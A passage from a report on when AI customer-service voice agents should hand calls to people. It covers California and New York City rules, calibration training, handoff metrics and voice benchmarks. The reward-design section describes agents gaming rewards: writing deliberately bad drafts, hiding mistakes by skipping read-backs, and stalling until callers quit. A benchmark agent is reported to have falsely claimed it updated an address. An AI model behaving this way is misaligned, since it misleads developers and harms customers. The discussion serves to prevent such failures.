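The company can meet its duty to let callers reach a person by accepting key presses, menu choices or spoken requests. An agent that accepts only the spoken word "representative" may satisfy the law, but it would be little use to people for whom speech recognition often fails, such as the stroke patient who could not get past Emma. A key press would be more dependable for callers who can manage it.

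Customers cannot sue under the law. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Missing the 15-minute target is not automatically a violation, because a company meets the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance.

There are several exceptions:

- Companies don't have to respond within 15 minutes to emails, web forms or voicemail.
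- Pharmacies can instead return a call within one business hour.
- Hospitals are exempt for nearly everything related to health care, including appointments and billing.
- Credit-reporting agencies and lines reserved for other businesses are exempt, as are telephone and water services that comply with certain state rules.
- A company is not liable if an emergency, an unforeseen event or an outage of information technology makes it unable to comply.

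The hospital exception is striking because Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) argued for the bill partly by saying that delays can affect access to medications and health care. The outage exception may also matter, because it is unclear whether it would excuse a company whose employees were ready to take calls but whose broken agent could not connect anyone to them.

The law also bans companies from presenting a chatbot as human, and requires them to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if customers would probably be misled. It has no matching rule for companies that present a human as a chatbot, so it would not require them to disclose hidden remote workers.

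### What New York City proposes

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed broader but less strict rules on October 20, 2026. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the rules would apply to companies of any size doing business in the city if technology handles all or substantially all of the communication. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* reports that they would also cover ordinary phone menus and require companies to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a person.

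Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, describes a duty to connect customers to a person quickly if the chatbot can't help. The draft rule appears to be more flexible. As Chatbots Behaving Badly explains, the city would presume that a company with no route to a person is breaking the rule, but the company could try to rebut the presumption. A valid route would be a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is free or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could offer an alternative, such as a contact form or a callback.

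| | California's law | New York City's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Any that do business in the city |
| Time limit | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | No fixed limit |
| Telling customers about the machine | If they would probably be misled | Always, at the start |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 |
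| Status | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Proposed, with no effective date |

The city's fines are low for a large company. In the invented example, the company saved $1,000 a week by making handoffs harder, so a single $525 fine would not deter it for long. The fines' effect will depend on whether the city counts each bad call as a violation or the whole system as a single violation.

The proposal goes further than California's law. It would also prohibit companies from repeatedly and unreasonably sending customers to menus that don't address their problem, or giving them irrelevant or wrong answers. A customer treated this way by a confused agent would have grounds for a complaint even without having asked for a person.

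Companies would also have to compile figures at least once a year, including the number of conversations that the system resolved without a transfer and the number that involved a customer who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure is a useful check on the first. If half of the people who gave up in the invented example called again within three days, these repeat calls would rise from 25 to 90 a week, even as the containment rate improved. Chatbots Behaving Badly points out that the second figure would still miss customers who gave up for good. The required records also wouldn't show whether the employee who took over solved the problem.

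The department scheduled a hearing for November 19 and is taking comments until December, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, told reporters that the start date depends on how many comments it receives and that companies would have a transition period.

### What businesses object to

Businesses in California objected mainly to an earlier draft of the bill, which required businesses to provide a person within five minutes and limited total hold time to ten. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called these limits too rigid. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, added in a coalition letter that the draft covered even free services and could apply to people who were not in California at the time.

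The objection to the time limit was reasonable, at least for small offices. The receptionist from the previous section can handle 20 calls an hour, so 10 handoffs an hour would keep them busy only half the time. About 4% of callers would wait more than 15 minutes, but 22% would wait more than five. With 16 handoffs an hour, 29% would wait more than 15 minutes and 57% more than five.

Large companies can meet a deadline much more easily because their employees share one queue. If ten receptionists shared 160 handoffs an hour, each would be as busy as a single receptionist handling 16, but only about 1.5% of callers would wait more than five minutes. This objection is much weaker against the final law, which covers only very large companies, gives them 15 minutes and lets them offer an appointment instead. Sudden surges can still overwhelm a large team, but the law allows for emergencies and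 unforeseen events.

The legislature also addressed some of the concerns about scope by defining services in the final law as those that customers pay for and excluding free options.

The US Chamber of Commerce has made a similar argument about scope in New York. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, warns that broad definitions could cover routine customer-service tools that pose little risk. That testimony concerns separate bills before the City Council, but the department's proposal is open to the same criticism because it covers simple phone menus. The criticism is weaker against the proposal because a caller who can't get past a menu has the same problem whether or not the menu uses AI, and a small shop could comply cheaply by taking messages and promising a time for the reply.

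A more serious drawback is that easy access to people could lengthen the queue for everyone, as happened at the Gordon House surgery when patients learned how to force a transfer. A company can hire more staff or improve the agent so that fewer callers want a transfer. Making the transfer option harder to find would also shorten the queue, but it would hurt the callers who most need help.

### Callers who don't know to ask

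A right to ask for a person helps only callers who know something is wrong. It would have helped Susskind, because he heard the agent repeat the wrong pizza order. But if an agent books Thursday instead of Friday and the caller doesn't notice, the caller will hang up without asking for a person.

In the invented example, 80 of the 1,000 callers had an unnoticed mistake after the company made handoffs harder. Even if every caller who asked for a person reached one immediately, these 80 wouldn't benefit, because they had no reason to ask. New York's ban on repeated wrong answers wouldn't help them much either, because the wrong booking happened only once and they don't yet know they have anything to complain about.

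A written confirmation would give the caller another chance to spot the agent's mistake, if they read it in time. An employee listening in might also catch it during the call. Otherwise, the handoff will happen only if the agent detects the mistake itself.

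## How to train an agent to know when to stop

An agent can hand off at the right time only if it realistically estimates how likely it is to be correct. Language models tend to be overconfident, partly because of how developers score them.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is only 10% sure should still guess, because a guess earns 0.1 points on average. Of ten popular tests that the researchers examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know" or for asking what the question means. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, so models learn to guess.

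*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of obscure facts. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

A voice agent would learn the same habit if its developer rewarded correct orders but not handoffs. Even with a 30% chance of being right, the agent would get more reward on average by placing the order than by calling an employee.

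### A score that makes stopping worthwhile

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence the developer wants the model to have before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns an average of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

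This is more than 0 when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

With a threshold of 80%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.8/0.2 = 4 points. A model that is 90% likely to be right earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points on average by answering. At 70%, it would lose 0.5 points on average by answering, so it should say "I don't know". At exactly 80%, answering and saying "I don't know" have the same average score.

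A voice agent can also ask a question, so its score needs one more number. Suppose a correct order earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, a handoff earns 0, and each question costs 0.2 points for the caller's time. The best choice then depends on how much a question would help:

| Chance of being right | Place the order | Ask, then place it | Hand off | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, or 99% after a question | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0 | Place the order |
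| 80%, or 95% after a question | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | Ask |
| 50%, or 70% after a question | −1.5 | −0.7 | 0 | Hand off |

This is the cost rule from earlier in the report, expressed in points. The developer can use the points in reinforcement learning, where a model tries different responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The agent should get its points at the end of the call, because nobody knows whether a question was worth asking until the caller has answered it.

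### Why stating the threshold is not enough

Kalai and colleagues also suggest stating the threshold in the model's instructions. This would be convenient for voice agents, because a restaurant could lower the threshold during the lunch rush and a clinic could use the same model with a higher one.

Models don't follow such instructions reliably. In the 2026 paper, four leading models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

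Smaller models can respond to the wording of an instruction about when to abstain but not to the threshold it sets. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of openly available models. At a threshold of 75%, telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point.

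Moon then trained one model on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 30%, a threshold it hadn't been trained on, the model answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 50%, even though a lower threshold should produce more answers. Training on four thresholds mostly fixed this problem. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", which a developer could easily include in a voice agent's instructions, both versions went back to answering more than 90% of the questions.

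*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) separates two skills an agent needs: estimating its chance of being right and acting on that estimate. Eight models made predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then decided whether to act or hand the case to a person. How readily they handed off cases varied widely, even within a model family. GPT-5-mini handed off half the time when its accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so when its accuracy was 91%.

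The researchers then trained another model, Qwen3.5-9B, on worked examples of calculating the expected loss from an error. When the prompt supplied the accuracy, the model chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of task left out of training. Without that figure, it made one up and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. The arithmetic was easy to teach, so the accuracy estimate matters more. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) similarly concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that better calibration helps more than a better decision rule.

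A developer can keep the threshold out of the model and have ordinary software compare it with a confidence score. Moon found that this gave much better control, but the scores still had to suit the task. When Moon calibrated the scores on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, using a 75% threshold was worse than never answering.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can train a model to estimate its own accuracy by having it state its confidence and then scoring the estimate. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if the model is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower scores are better. If an agent is 80% confident in an order and is right, its Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it is wrong, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

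The best strategy is to be honest. Suppose an agent gets 70% of a certain kind of order right:

| Confidence it states | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.27 |

But a model trained only on the Brier score could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier score. A model that has a chance *p* of being right and states *p* as its confidence then scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. A wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, with an accurate confidence estimate.

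They trained a small language model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They compared it with a model trained only to answer correctly:

| | Trained on correctness | Trained on correctness and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar questions | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 37 points | 3 points |
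| Accuracy on six unfamiliar tests | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Average gap on unfamiliar tests | 46 points | 21 points |

The calibration gap on unfamiliar tests was 40 points before any training, and ordinary training widened it. The calibration reward cut the gap to 21 points, which is still far too large for a handoff rule. A clinic shouldn't rely on the confidence scores of an agent trained on restaurant orders. Temperature scaling could correct some of the remaining gap, but the clinic would need results from its own calls.

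The method also makes replies longer, because the model reasons about its uncertainty before stating its confidence. On the familiar questions, it used an average of 249 tokens, compared with 92 after ordinary training. When the researchers told it to skip this reasoning, it used 113 tokens and the gap rose only from 3 points to 9. The shorter version is probably better for a live call, where every extra second is noticeable.

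### Judging a question by what happens next

People who rate single replies may prefer an answer over a clarifying question, even when a request such as "a large pepperoni and mushroom" could mean one pizza or two.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) instead evaluates a clarifying question by the answer it leads to. The method simulates several users who ask the same thing but want different answers. Each user replies to the model's question, and the method checks whether the model's next response is what that user wanted.

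If six out of ten simulated callers want one pizza and four want two, placing an order for one satisfies six of them. Asking can satisfy all ten, so asking is the better response. If all ten want one pizza, both responses satisfy everyone, and the method breaks the tie in favour of placing the order so that the model isn't rewarded for asking unnecessary questions.

The researchers tested this on written factual questions, many of them ambiguous. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 on how well they matched what different users wanted. With Llama 2 as the base model, answering directly scored 21.4. Asking a question first scored 28.3 when the model was trained with ordinary ratings and 32.8 when it was trained with ratings based on the questions' results.

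The model learned what to ask better than it learned when to ask. A version that could choose between asking and answering scored 24.3. It was somewhat better than chance at recognising when its direct answer would be right (61.9%, compared with 55.4%). But its choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

The method also looks only one question ahead. *SpeakRL* (2025) trains an agent in written conversations of up to 20 turns with a simulated user, so the agent can learn to ask questions at several points.

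Training can go wrong in more ways when conversations are longer. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), the agent had to ask between zero and three questions to work out what a speaker was referring to. In one reinforcement learning run, it stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. Its average reward was still 0.881, compared with 0.918 for another training method, so a developer who watched only the reward might have missed the problem. Tracking easy and hard calls separately is safer.

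### Learning when repetition would help

A voice agent also has to learn whether asking the caller to repeat something would help. Ordinary training data can show that the recogniser got a word wrong, but not whether a repetition would have fixed the error. For example, a recogniser that writes "two" for "too" may do so again however clearly the caller speaks.

To get this information, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, ran the same speech recogniser on two sets of recordings of the same meetings and dinner parties, one from a distant microphone and one from microphones close to each speaker. Where the clearer recording changed the transcript, a repetition would probably help, so they trained a small program to flag those places. The system then asks only for the missing words, by saying "I didn't catch what you said between [one phrase] and [another]."

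When about 70% of its flags were correct, the program found 33% of the fixable errors in one collection of meetings and 39% in another, compared with 25% and 26% for the best earlier method. It did slightly worse than a simple uncertainty measure on the smallest collection.

Asking for repetitions removed 16% of the word errors in the first collection of meetings when the answers came from the close microphone, and 23% when a synthetic voice gave them. But this took about five interruptions a minute, which few callers would accept. An agent taking an order should interrupt much less often and ask only about words that affect the order. The researchers also warn that their system may interrupt speakers with under-represented accents more often, but they did not measure this.

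### Building a practice call

Real calls are a poor place for a new agent to learn, because its mistakes affect customers. A developer can start with simulated callers instead:

1. Give the caller a precise goal, such as one large pizza, half pepperoni and half cheese.
2. Have a language model play the caller. It can leave out details, use ambiguous wording or change its mind halfway through.
3. Turn its words into speech with different accents, and add noise and the distortion of a phone line.
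4. Let the agent talk to the caller and use a copy of the ordering system.
5. Compare the final order with the goal and award the points.

An evaluator can only tell whether an order is right if the caller's goal is unambiguous, even when their words aren't. In the simulated calls that Bogavelli and colleagues used, each caller therefore has a decision tree that determines what they would choose.

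Researchers have built most of the parts needed for this training, mainly to test agents. The callers in *τ-Voice* (2026) have seven personas with varied accents. They say "um", cough, and tell someone else in the room to hold on, while phones ring and dogs bark in the background. In *SpokenUS* (2026), the simulated user can interrupt the agent and say "Sorry, what was that?" without saying which part was unclear. The users in *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) interrupt and change their requests, but they all share one voice, so they can't teach an agent to handle accents. A developer who trains an agent on calls like these needs to set others aside for testing.

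Simulated callers make mistakes too. Bogavelli and colleagues had to repeat 12% of their simulated calls, almost always because the caller had not followed its instructions. If a caller told to order one pizza asks for two, the training will penalise an agent that correctly enters two. The developer should check the caller's side of each conversation and discard faulty calls before awarding points.

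Simulated callers can also be too easy to understand. In Peng and colleagues' tests on noisy financial calls, asking questions removed more than 45% of the word errors when the system received the simulated speakers' answers as text, but only about 30% when the answers passed through speech recognition. An agent trained on text answers would learn to overestimate how much its questions help.

The simulated callers in *τ-Voice* receive the agent's words as text, so they never mishear it. Real callers sometimes do, and they may also fail to notice when the agent reads back the wrong order, as people overlooked faulty recommendations in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. If simulated callers catch every mistake, the agent will learn to guess freely and let the caller correct it, so the developer should make some of them distracted.

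### Labelling the right moment to hand off

A simulated call can be paused, copied and continued many times, which makes it possible to work out when the agent should have handed off. At each turn, the developer makes 20 copies of the call, lets the agent finish each one without handing off, and counts the correct orders. With a threshold of 80%, the pizza call might look like this:

| Point in the call | Correct orders | Label |
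|---|---|---|
| The caller has given the order | 18 of 20 (90%) | Carry on |
| The caller has corrected it once | 13 of 20 (65%) | Hand off |
| The caller has corrected it twice | 5 of 20 (25%) | Hand off |

The agent should have handed off after the first correction. These copies include any questions the agent asks later, so the label accounts for the agent's chance of repairing the mistake.

With only twenty copies, a result of 65% could easily be off by 20 points, so the developer should run more copies when a result is close to the threshold. The labels also go out of date. If the agent later learns to handle half-and-half pizzas, the old labels will teach it to hand off calls it could complete.

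*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) uses a similar label for questions about recordings. It has a speech model answer each question ten times and labels the question with the share of wrong answers. It then trains a small detector to predict that share from the model's internal activity before the model answers. A voice agent could use such a detector without generating ten answers during the call.

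### What real call logs leave out

Simulated calls can't cover everything real callers do, so a developer will eventually want to train on real ones. The restaurant may find out whether an order the agent kept was right, but the logs of real calls can't show whether the agent would have succeeded with an order it handed off.

Suppose an agent hands off 200 of 1,000 orders and employees get nearly all 200 right. The log doesn't show whether the agent would have gotten 20 of those orders right by itself, in which case the handoffs were well chosen, or 180, in which case most were needless.

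One remedy is to have the agent draft the order before the handoff without showing it to the employee or the caller. The developer later compares the draft with the order the employee entered. Similarly, each model in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment makes its prediction before deciding whether to hand off, so the researchers can score every prediction.

Comparing the agent's draft order at handoff with the order the employee places doesn't affect customers, but it only measures what would have happened if the agent had placed the order at that moment. It can't show whether one more question from the agent would have cleared up the confusion, because the employee asked the next question instead. The employee's order can also be wrong, or the caller may have changed their mind after the handoff. The employee should not see the draft before placing the order, since they might copy its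 mistakes.

To estimate how many handoffs are needless, the restaurant could let the agent keep a random 10% of the orders it would normally hand off and have it read each one back. If the agent keeps 20 of 200 such orders in a week and gets 14 right, about 70% of the handoffs were probably needless. That estimate could be off by about 20 percentage points, but after ten weeks the margin would shrink to about 6.

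With the restaurant costs used earlier, keeping an order with a 70% chance of being right costs 72 cents more than handing it off, so the experiment would cost about $14 a week. The experiment would be indefensible for prescriptions or possible emergencies. The agent should never keep a caller who has asked for a person.

Calls that the agent doesn't hand off also need checking. If a caller doesn't notice a wrong order or complain about it, the log will record a success, and training on it will teach the agent to repeat the mistake. Employees can listen to a random sample of these calls to find errors that nobody reported.

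### Presto's argument for fewer interventions

Presto, a drive-thru AI company, relied on off-site workers to enter most of its orders. In 2024, interim chief executive Gee Lefevre said these workers stepped in too often and kept the agent from learning to handle unusual cases, according to Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*. A new version, Pure AI, had no off-site workers and more freedom to continue when it was unsure, though it could still ask a restaurant employee for help.

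Lefevre had a point, because when a worker takes over early, nobody sees whether the agent would have recovered, and an unseen draft can't show this either. But the worker also supplies the correct order, and an agent can learn more from a customer's words paired with that order than from a mistake nobody noticed. If Presto removed the workers without checking the results some other way, it may have lost more information than it gained.

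The bigger objection is that customers suffer from the agent's errors. Presto warned the restaurants in the test that Pure AI would probably do worse at first, but their customers had not agreed to help train it, and a wrong order could seriously harm someone with an allergy.

Presto could have learned much of the same information from fewer customers. Suppose employees get 97% of the 300 orders they now take right, and the agent would get 70% right. Letting the agent keep all 300 would add about 81 wrong orders. Letting it keep a random 30 would add about eight, and it could still learn from employees' corrections on the other 270.

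Lefevre said Pure AI soon became much more efficient than the version with human help but declined to give figures. Greater efficiency could just mean fewer interventions. Presto was also short of money, so it had a reason to remove workers whether or not this helped the agent learn. Without accuracy figures from before and after, we can't tell whether the plan worked.

### How a reward can backfire

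An agent learns to do whatever earns the most reward, which may not be what the developer wanted. A reward for handing off at the right time can fail in two opposite ways.

An agent penalized too heavily for mistakes can learn to hand off everything. Suppose a new agent gets 60% of its orders right, and it gains 1 point for each correct order and loses 4 for each wrong one. Placing an order then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 on average, while a handoff scores 0. The agent will learn to stop placing orders, so it will never discover that it could get better at them. Moon cites a 2026 study by Che and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning can collapse this way into a model that always declines to answer.

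The developer can start with a smaller penalty and raise it as the agent improves. With a penalty of 1 point, the same agent would earn 0.2 points per order and keep practising. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

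Unseen drafts create another loophole. If the agent earns points for handing off orders that its draft got wrong, it can write a bad draft on purpose and then hand off. As with the trick of giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, the solution is to give the agent points for a correct draft whether or not it hands off.

**Avoiding handoffs.** A company that wants a higher containment rate might subtract a point for each handoff. Placing an order earns 5*p* − 4 points on average, so it now scores better than a handoff whenever *p* is above 60%. The threshold was 80% before the penalty, although wrong orders are as harmful as before.

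Unnoticed errors have the same effect. If customers report only half of the wrong orders and the log counts the rest as correct, the average reward becomes 2.5*p* − 1.5, and the threshold is again 60%. With both problems, the threshold falls to 20%. The agent would also earn more reward by making its mistakes harder to notice, for example by skipping the read-back.

In simulated calls, errors don't go unnoticed because the developer knows what each caller wanted. In real calls, the developer has to estimate how many errors go unreported and increase the penalty for errors to match. Calls where the caller hangs up before getting help should count as failures, or the agent can avoid a handoff by talking until the caller gives up. Developers can still reasonably penalize handoffs, but the penalty should reflect employees' time and callers' waits, not a target for how many calls the agent handles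 alone.

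## How to test whether an agent hands off at the right time

A company can easily count how often its agent hands off calls. To judge whether the agent handed off the right ones, the company also needs to know what happened on the calls the agent kept, and what would have happened on the others if the agent had kept them too.

### Sorting 1,000 calls

Suppose a pizzeria tests Agent A on 1,000 simulated calls. It can rerun each call with handoffs switched off, so it knows whether the agent would have gotten every order right:

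| | Agent's order right | Agent's order wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent kept the call | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Agent handed off | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

In 32 of the 40 wrong orders that it kept, the agent gave no sign of having noticed a problem. In the other eight, it said that something might be wrong but carried on anyway. These counts give the main measures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
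|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of kept calls | 760 / 800 | 95% |
| Silent-error rate | 32 / 800 | 4% |
| Missed handoffs, as a share of orders the agent gets wrong | 40 / 160 | 25% |
| Needless handoffs, as a share of all handoffs | 80 / 200 | 40% |
| Needless handoffs, as a share of orders the agent gets right | 80 / 840 | 9.5% |

The last two rows describe the same 80 calls, so a supplier can make its agent look hesitant or decisive by choosing what to divide by. The missed-handoff figure also slightly overstates how often the agent should have handed off, because one more question might have fixed some of the 40 orders, and an employee would have gotten a few of them wrong too.

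Now suppose Agent B would also get 840 of the orders right, and also hands off 200 calls, but picks them at random:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without handoffs | 84% | 84% |
| Calls that employees take over | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong orders kept | 40 | 128 |
| Silent errors | 32 (4%) | 112 (14%) |
| Needless handoffs | 80 | 168 |
| Total cost | $456 | $984 |

As in the earlier restaurant example, a wrong order costs $6, a handoff costs 90 cents, and employees have a 3% error rate. Agent B costs more than twice as much as the other agent, but a buyer who saw only the accuracy and the intervention rate could not tell them apart.

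### Calibration is not enough

Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. They sort calls into bins by confidence score and compute

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of calls in a bin and *N* is the total. Agent A's calls might fall into three bins:

| Calls | Average confidence | Orders right | Gap |
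|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| 300 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 200 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 6 points.

Agent B can get a calibration error of zero, lower than Agent A's, by giving every order a score of 84%, because it gets 84% of orders right. But those scores contain no information about which orders are wrong. Agent A's scores are less well calibrated but much more useful. Its overconfidence does no harm at the restaurant's threshold of 82%, because each bin still falls on the correct side of the threshold.

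A better test of the scores is a curve of the error rate against the share of calls kept. The tester ranks the calls from most to least confident, then works out the error rate if the agent keeps only the top half, the top 80%, and so on:

| Share of calls kept | Agent A's errors | Agent B's errors | Errors with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 16% | 0% |
| 80% | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| 90% | 11% | 16% | 7% |
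| 100% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

If the pizzeria can tolerate errors on 5% of kept calls, Agent A can handle 80% of the calls, while Agent B can't meet the target no matter how few calls it keeps. Developers can also use the curve to see what an update changed. A model that understands callers better will make fewer errors when it keeps every call. If only its ability to recognise its own errors has improved, its error rate will stay the same when it keeps every call and fall when it hands some off.

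### Scoring the timing

None of these measures depends on when the agent hands off. An agent that transfers the half-and-half pizza order after the customer's first correction scores the same as one that waits until the sixth.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Time to Transfer*, proposed a score that gives partial credit for a handoff near the right moment. If the agent hands off *d* messages too early or too late, it earns

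exp(−*d*² / 2*T*²)

where *T* sets how tolerant the score is. A handoff that is one message off earns 0.61 with a *T* of 1, 0.88 with a *T* of 2, and 0.95 with a *T* of 3. An agent that hands off a conversation that never needed it scores 0, as does one that never hands off a conversation that did. Correctly keeping a conversation scores 1.

The full formula has a weight, λ, for companies that consider late handoffs worse than early ones. It replaces 2*T*² with 2*T*²(1 − λ) for late handoffs and 2*T*²(1 + λ) for early ones. With λ at 0.5 and *T* at 1, a handoff scores 0.37 if it is one message late and 0.72 if it is one message early. A company short of employees could use a negative λ, which penalizes early handoffs more.

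The researchers tested the score on 7,500 written conversations between customers and a chatbot on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Experts marked about 19% of the messages as points where a person should have taken over, for example because the customer asked for one, got an unsatisfactory answer or had to repeat something. The researchers then trained a program to find these points from the difficulty of the wording, the customer's emotion, and similarities to earlier messages. With a *T* of 1, it scored 73 out of 100 on conversations about clothing and 72 on makeup, compared with 66 and 68 for the best existing method. Removing any one of the three kinds of information lowered its score by 3–6 points.

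The score is flawed for live agents because it averages over only the moments the program flags and doesn't penalize the ones it misses. In one of the researchers' examples, a person should have taken over at message 7, 9 or 12. Their program flagged messages 7, 9, 10 and 12, for a score of 0.90. A program that flagged only message 12, where the customer asks whether any human is there, would score a perfect 1. A live agent hands off only once, so it makes more sense to compare its handoff with the earliest right moment. Waiting until message 12 would then score 0.25, even with a *T* of 3.

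The data also provide little evidence about needless handoffs, because more than nine in ten of the conversations contained a moment that needed a human. A follow-up, *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (2021), used the same score with λ set to 0, so it treated early and late handoffs alike.

Text chats leave out much of what goes wrong on the phone, such as misheard words, silences and interruptions, so the experts could not mark these problems. They marked signs of trouble visible in the text, so they would miss a wrong order that nobody noticed. Counting messages is also a poor way to measure delay on a call, because one turn may take two seconds and another twenty. A voice test should record how many seconds late the handoff was and whether the agent had already done something irreversible.

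### Current voice benchmarks

*τ-Voice* is the best-known test of whether voice agents complete tasks. It is the spoken version of τ-bench, a customer-service test for text agents, and has 278 tasks, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle or changing a flight. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's words, a synthetic voice speaks them, and software adds phone-line distortion. Every two seconds, the language model also decides whether the caller should interrupt or say "mm-hmm". The agent passes if the company's database ends in the correct state and the agent has told the caller what it needed to.

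In the original tests, published in March 2026, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Three voice models completed 31–51% with clear audio and American accents, and 26–38% with varied accents, noise and interruptions. On the retail tasks, accents alone lowered the average completion rate by 10 points, interruptions and other turn-taking behavior by 7, and noise by 4. Accents lowered the rate for xAI's model by 18 points but for Google's by only one.

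Two people then examined 91 failed calls and found that the agent had made the first critical mistake in 77 of them. The most common obstacle was confirming the caller's identity. Sierra, an AI company that helped build the test, explains that once the agent mishears a name or email address, everything afterwards fails. Some failures were silent, as when one agent told a caller that it had updated a shipping address without making any tool call.

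Voice models have since closed most of the gap. Sierra's later account of *τ-Voice* puts the best score at 67% in April 2026. In December, Artificial Analysis listed these scores, apparently on the original version of the test:

| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (high reasoning) | 82.8% |
| Gemini 4 Live (high reasoning) | 75.0% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra as its text model | 74.5% |
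| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% |

The two-point gap between voice (82.8%) and text (85%) is not a reliable measure of how far voice trails text, because the 85% comes from older text models and scores depend heavily on the set-up. The model that scored 67% in Sierra's account scored 52% when Artificial Analysis ran the test, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*.

*τ-Voice* reveals little about whether an agent hands off at the right time. Its retail instructions allow the agent to transfer a caller only if it lacks the power to fulfil the request, so confusion is not a valid reason. An agent that hands off because it can't make out a caller's name after several spellings fails the task, just as it would if it had changed the wrong order. Kalai and colleagues criticised this kind of exam scoring, in which a blank earns no more than a wrong answer. A needless handoff also fails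 if the task required a change to the database, but it may pass if the agent should have refused the request, because the database should then stay as it is.

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a newer test, τ-Entity, that focuses on how agents repair misunderstandings. The agent phones a customer to collect one missing detail, such as a medication or an email address, and decides when to ask for a spelling or read the answer back. It makes each call three times, with ordinary audio, a very noisy line and heavily altered speech, and passes only if it gets the detail right every time. An agent that succeeded 90% of the time in each condition would pass about 73% of the tasks if its errors were independent. An agent that gives up on a garbled medicine name and asks a colleague for help can't pass, even if that would be sensible at a real clinic.

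The benchmark *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* uses only recordings of real people, including their hesitations and other disfluencies. *DuplexWorld* (2026) measures how often an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. It also compares recent voice benchmarks on features such as timing, naturalness and reliability, but not on handoffs.

### Tests in which handing off can be right

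A few tests do treat a handoff as a possible right answer, though the clearest examples use text:

| Test | Caller | Can a handoff be right? | Does a needless handoff count against the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
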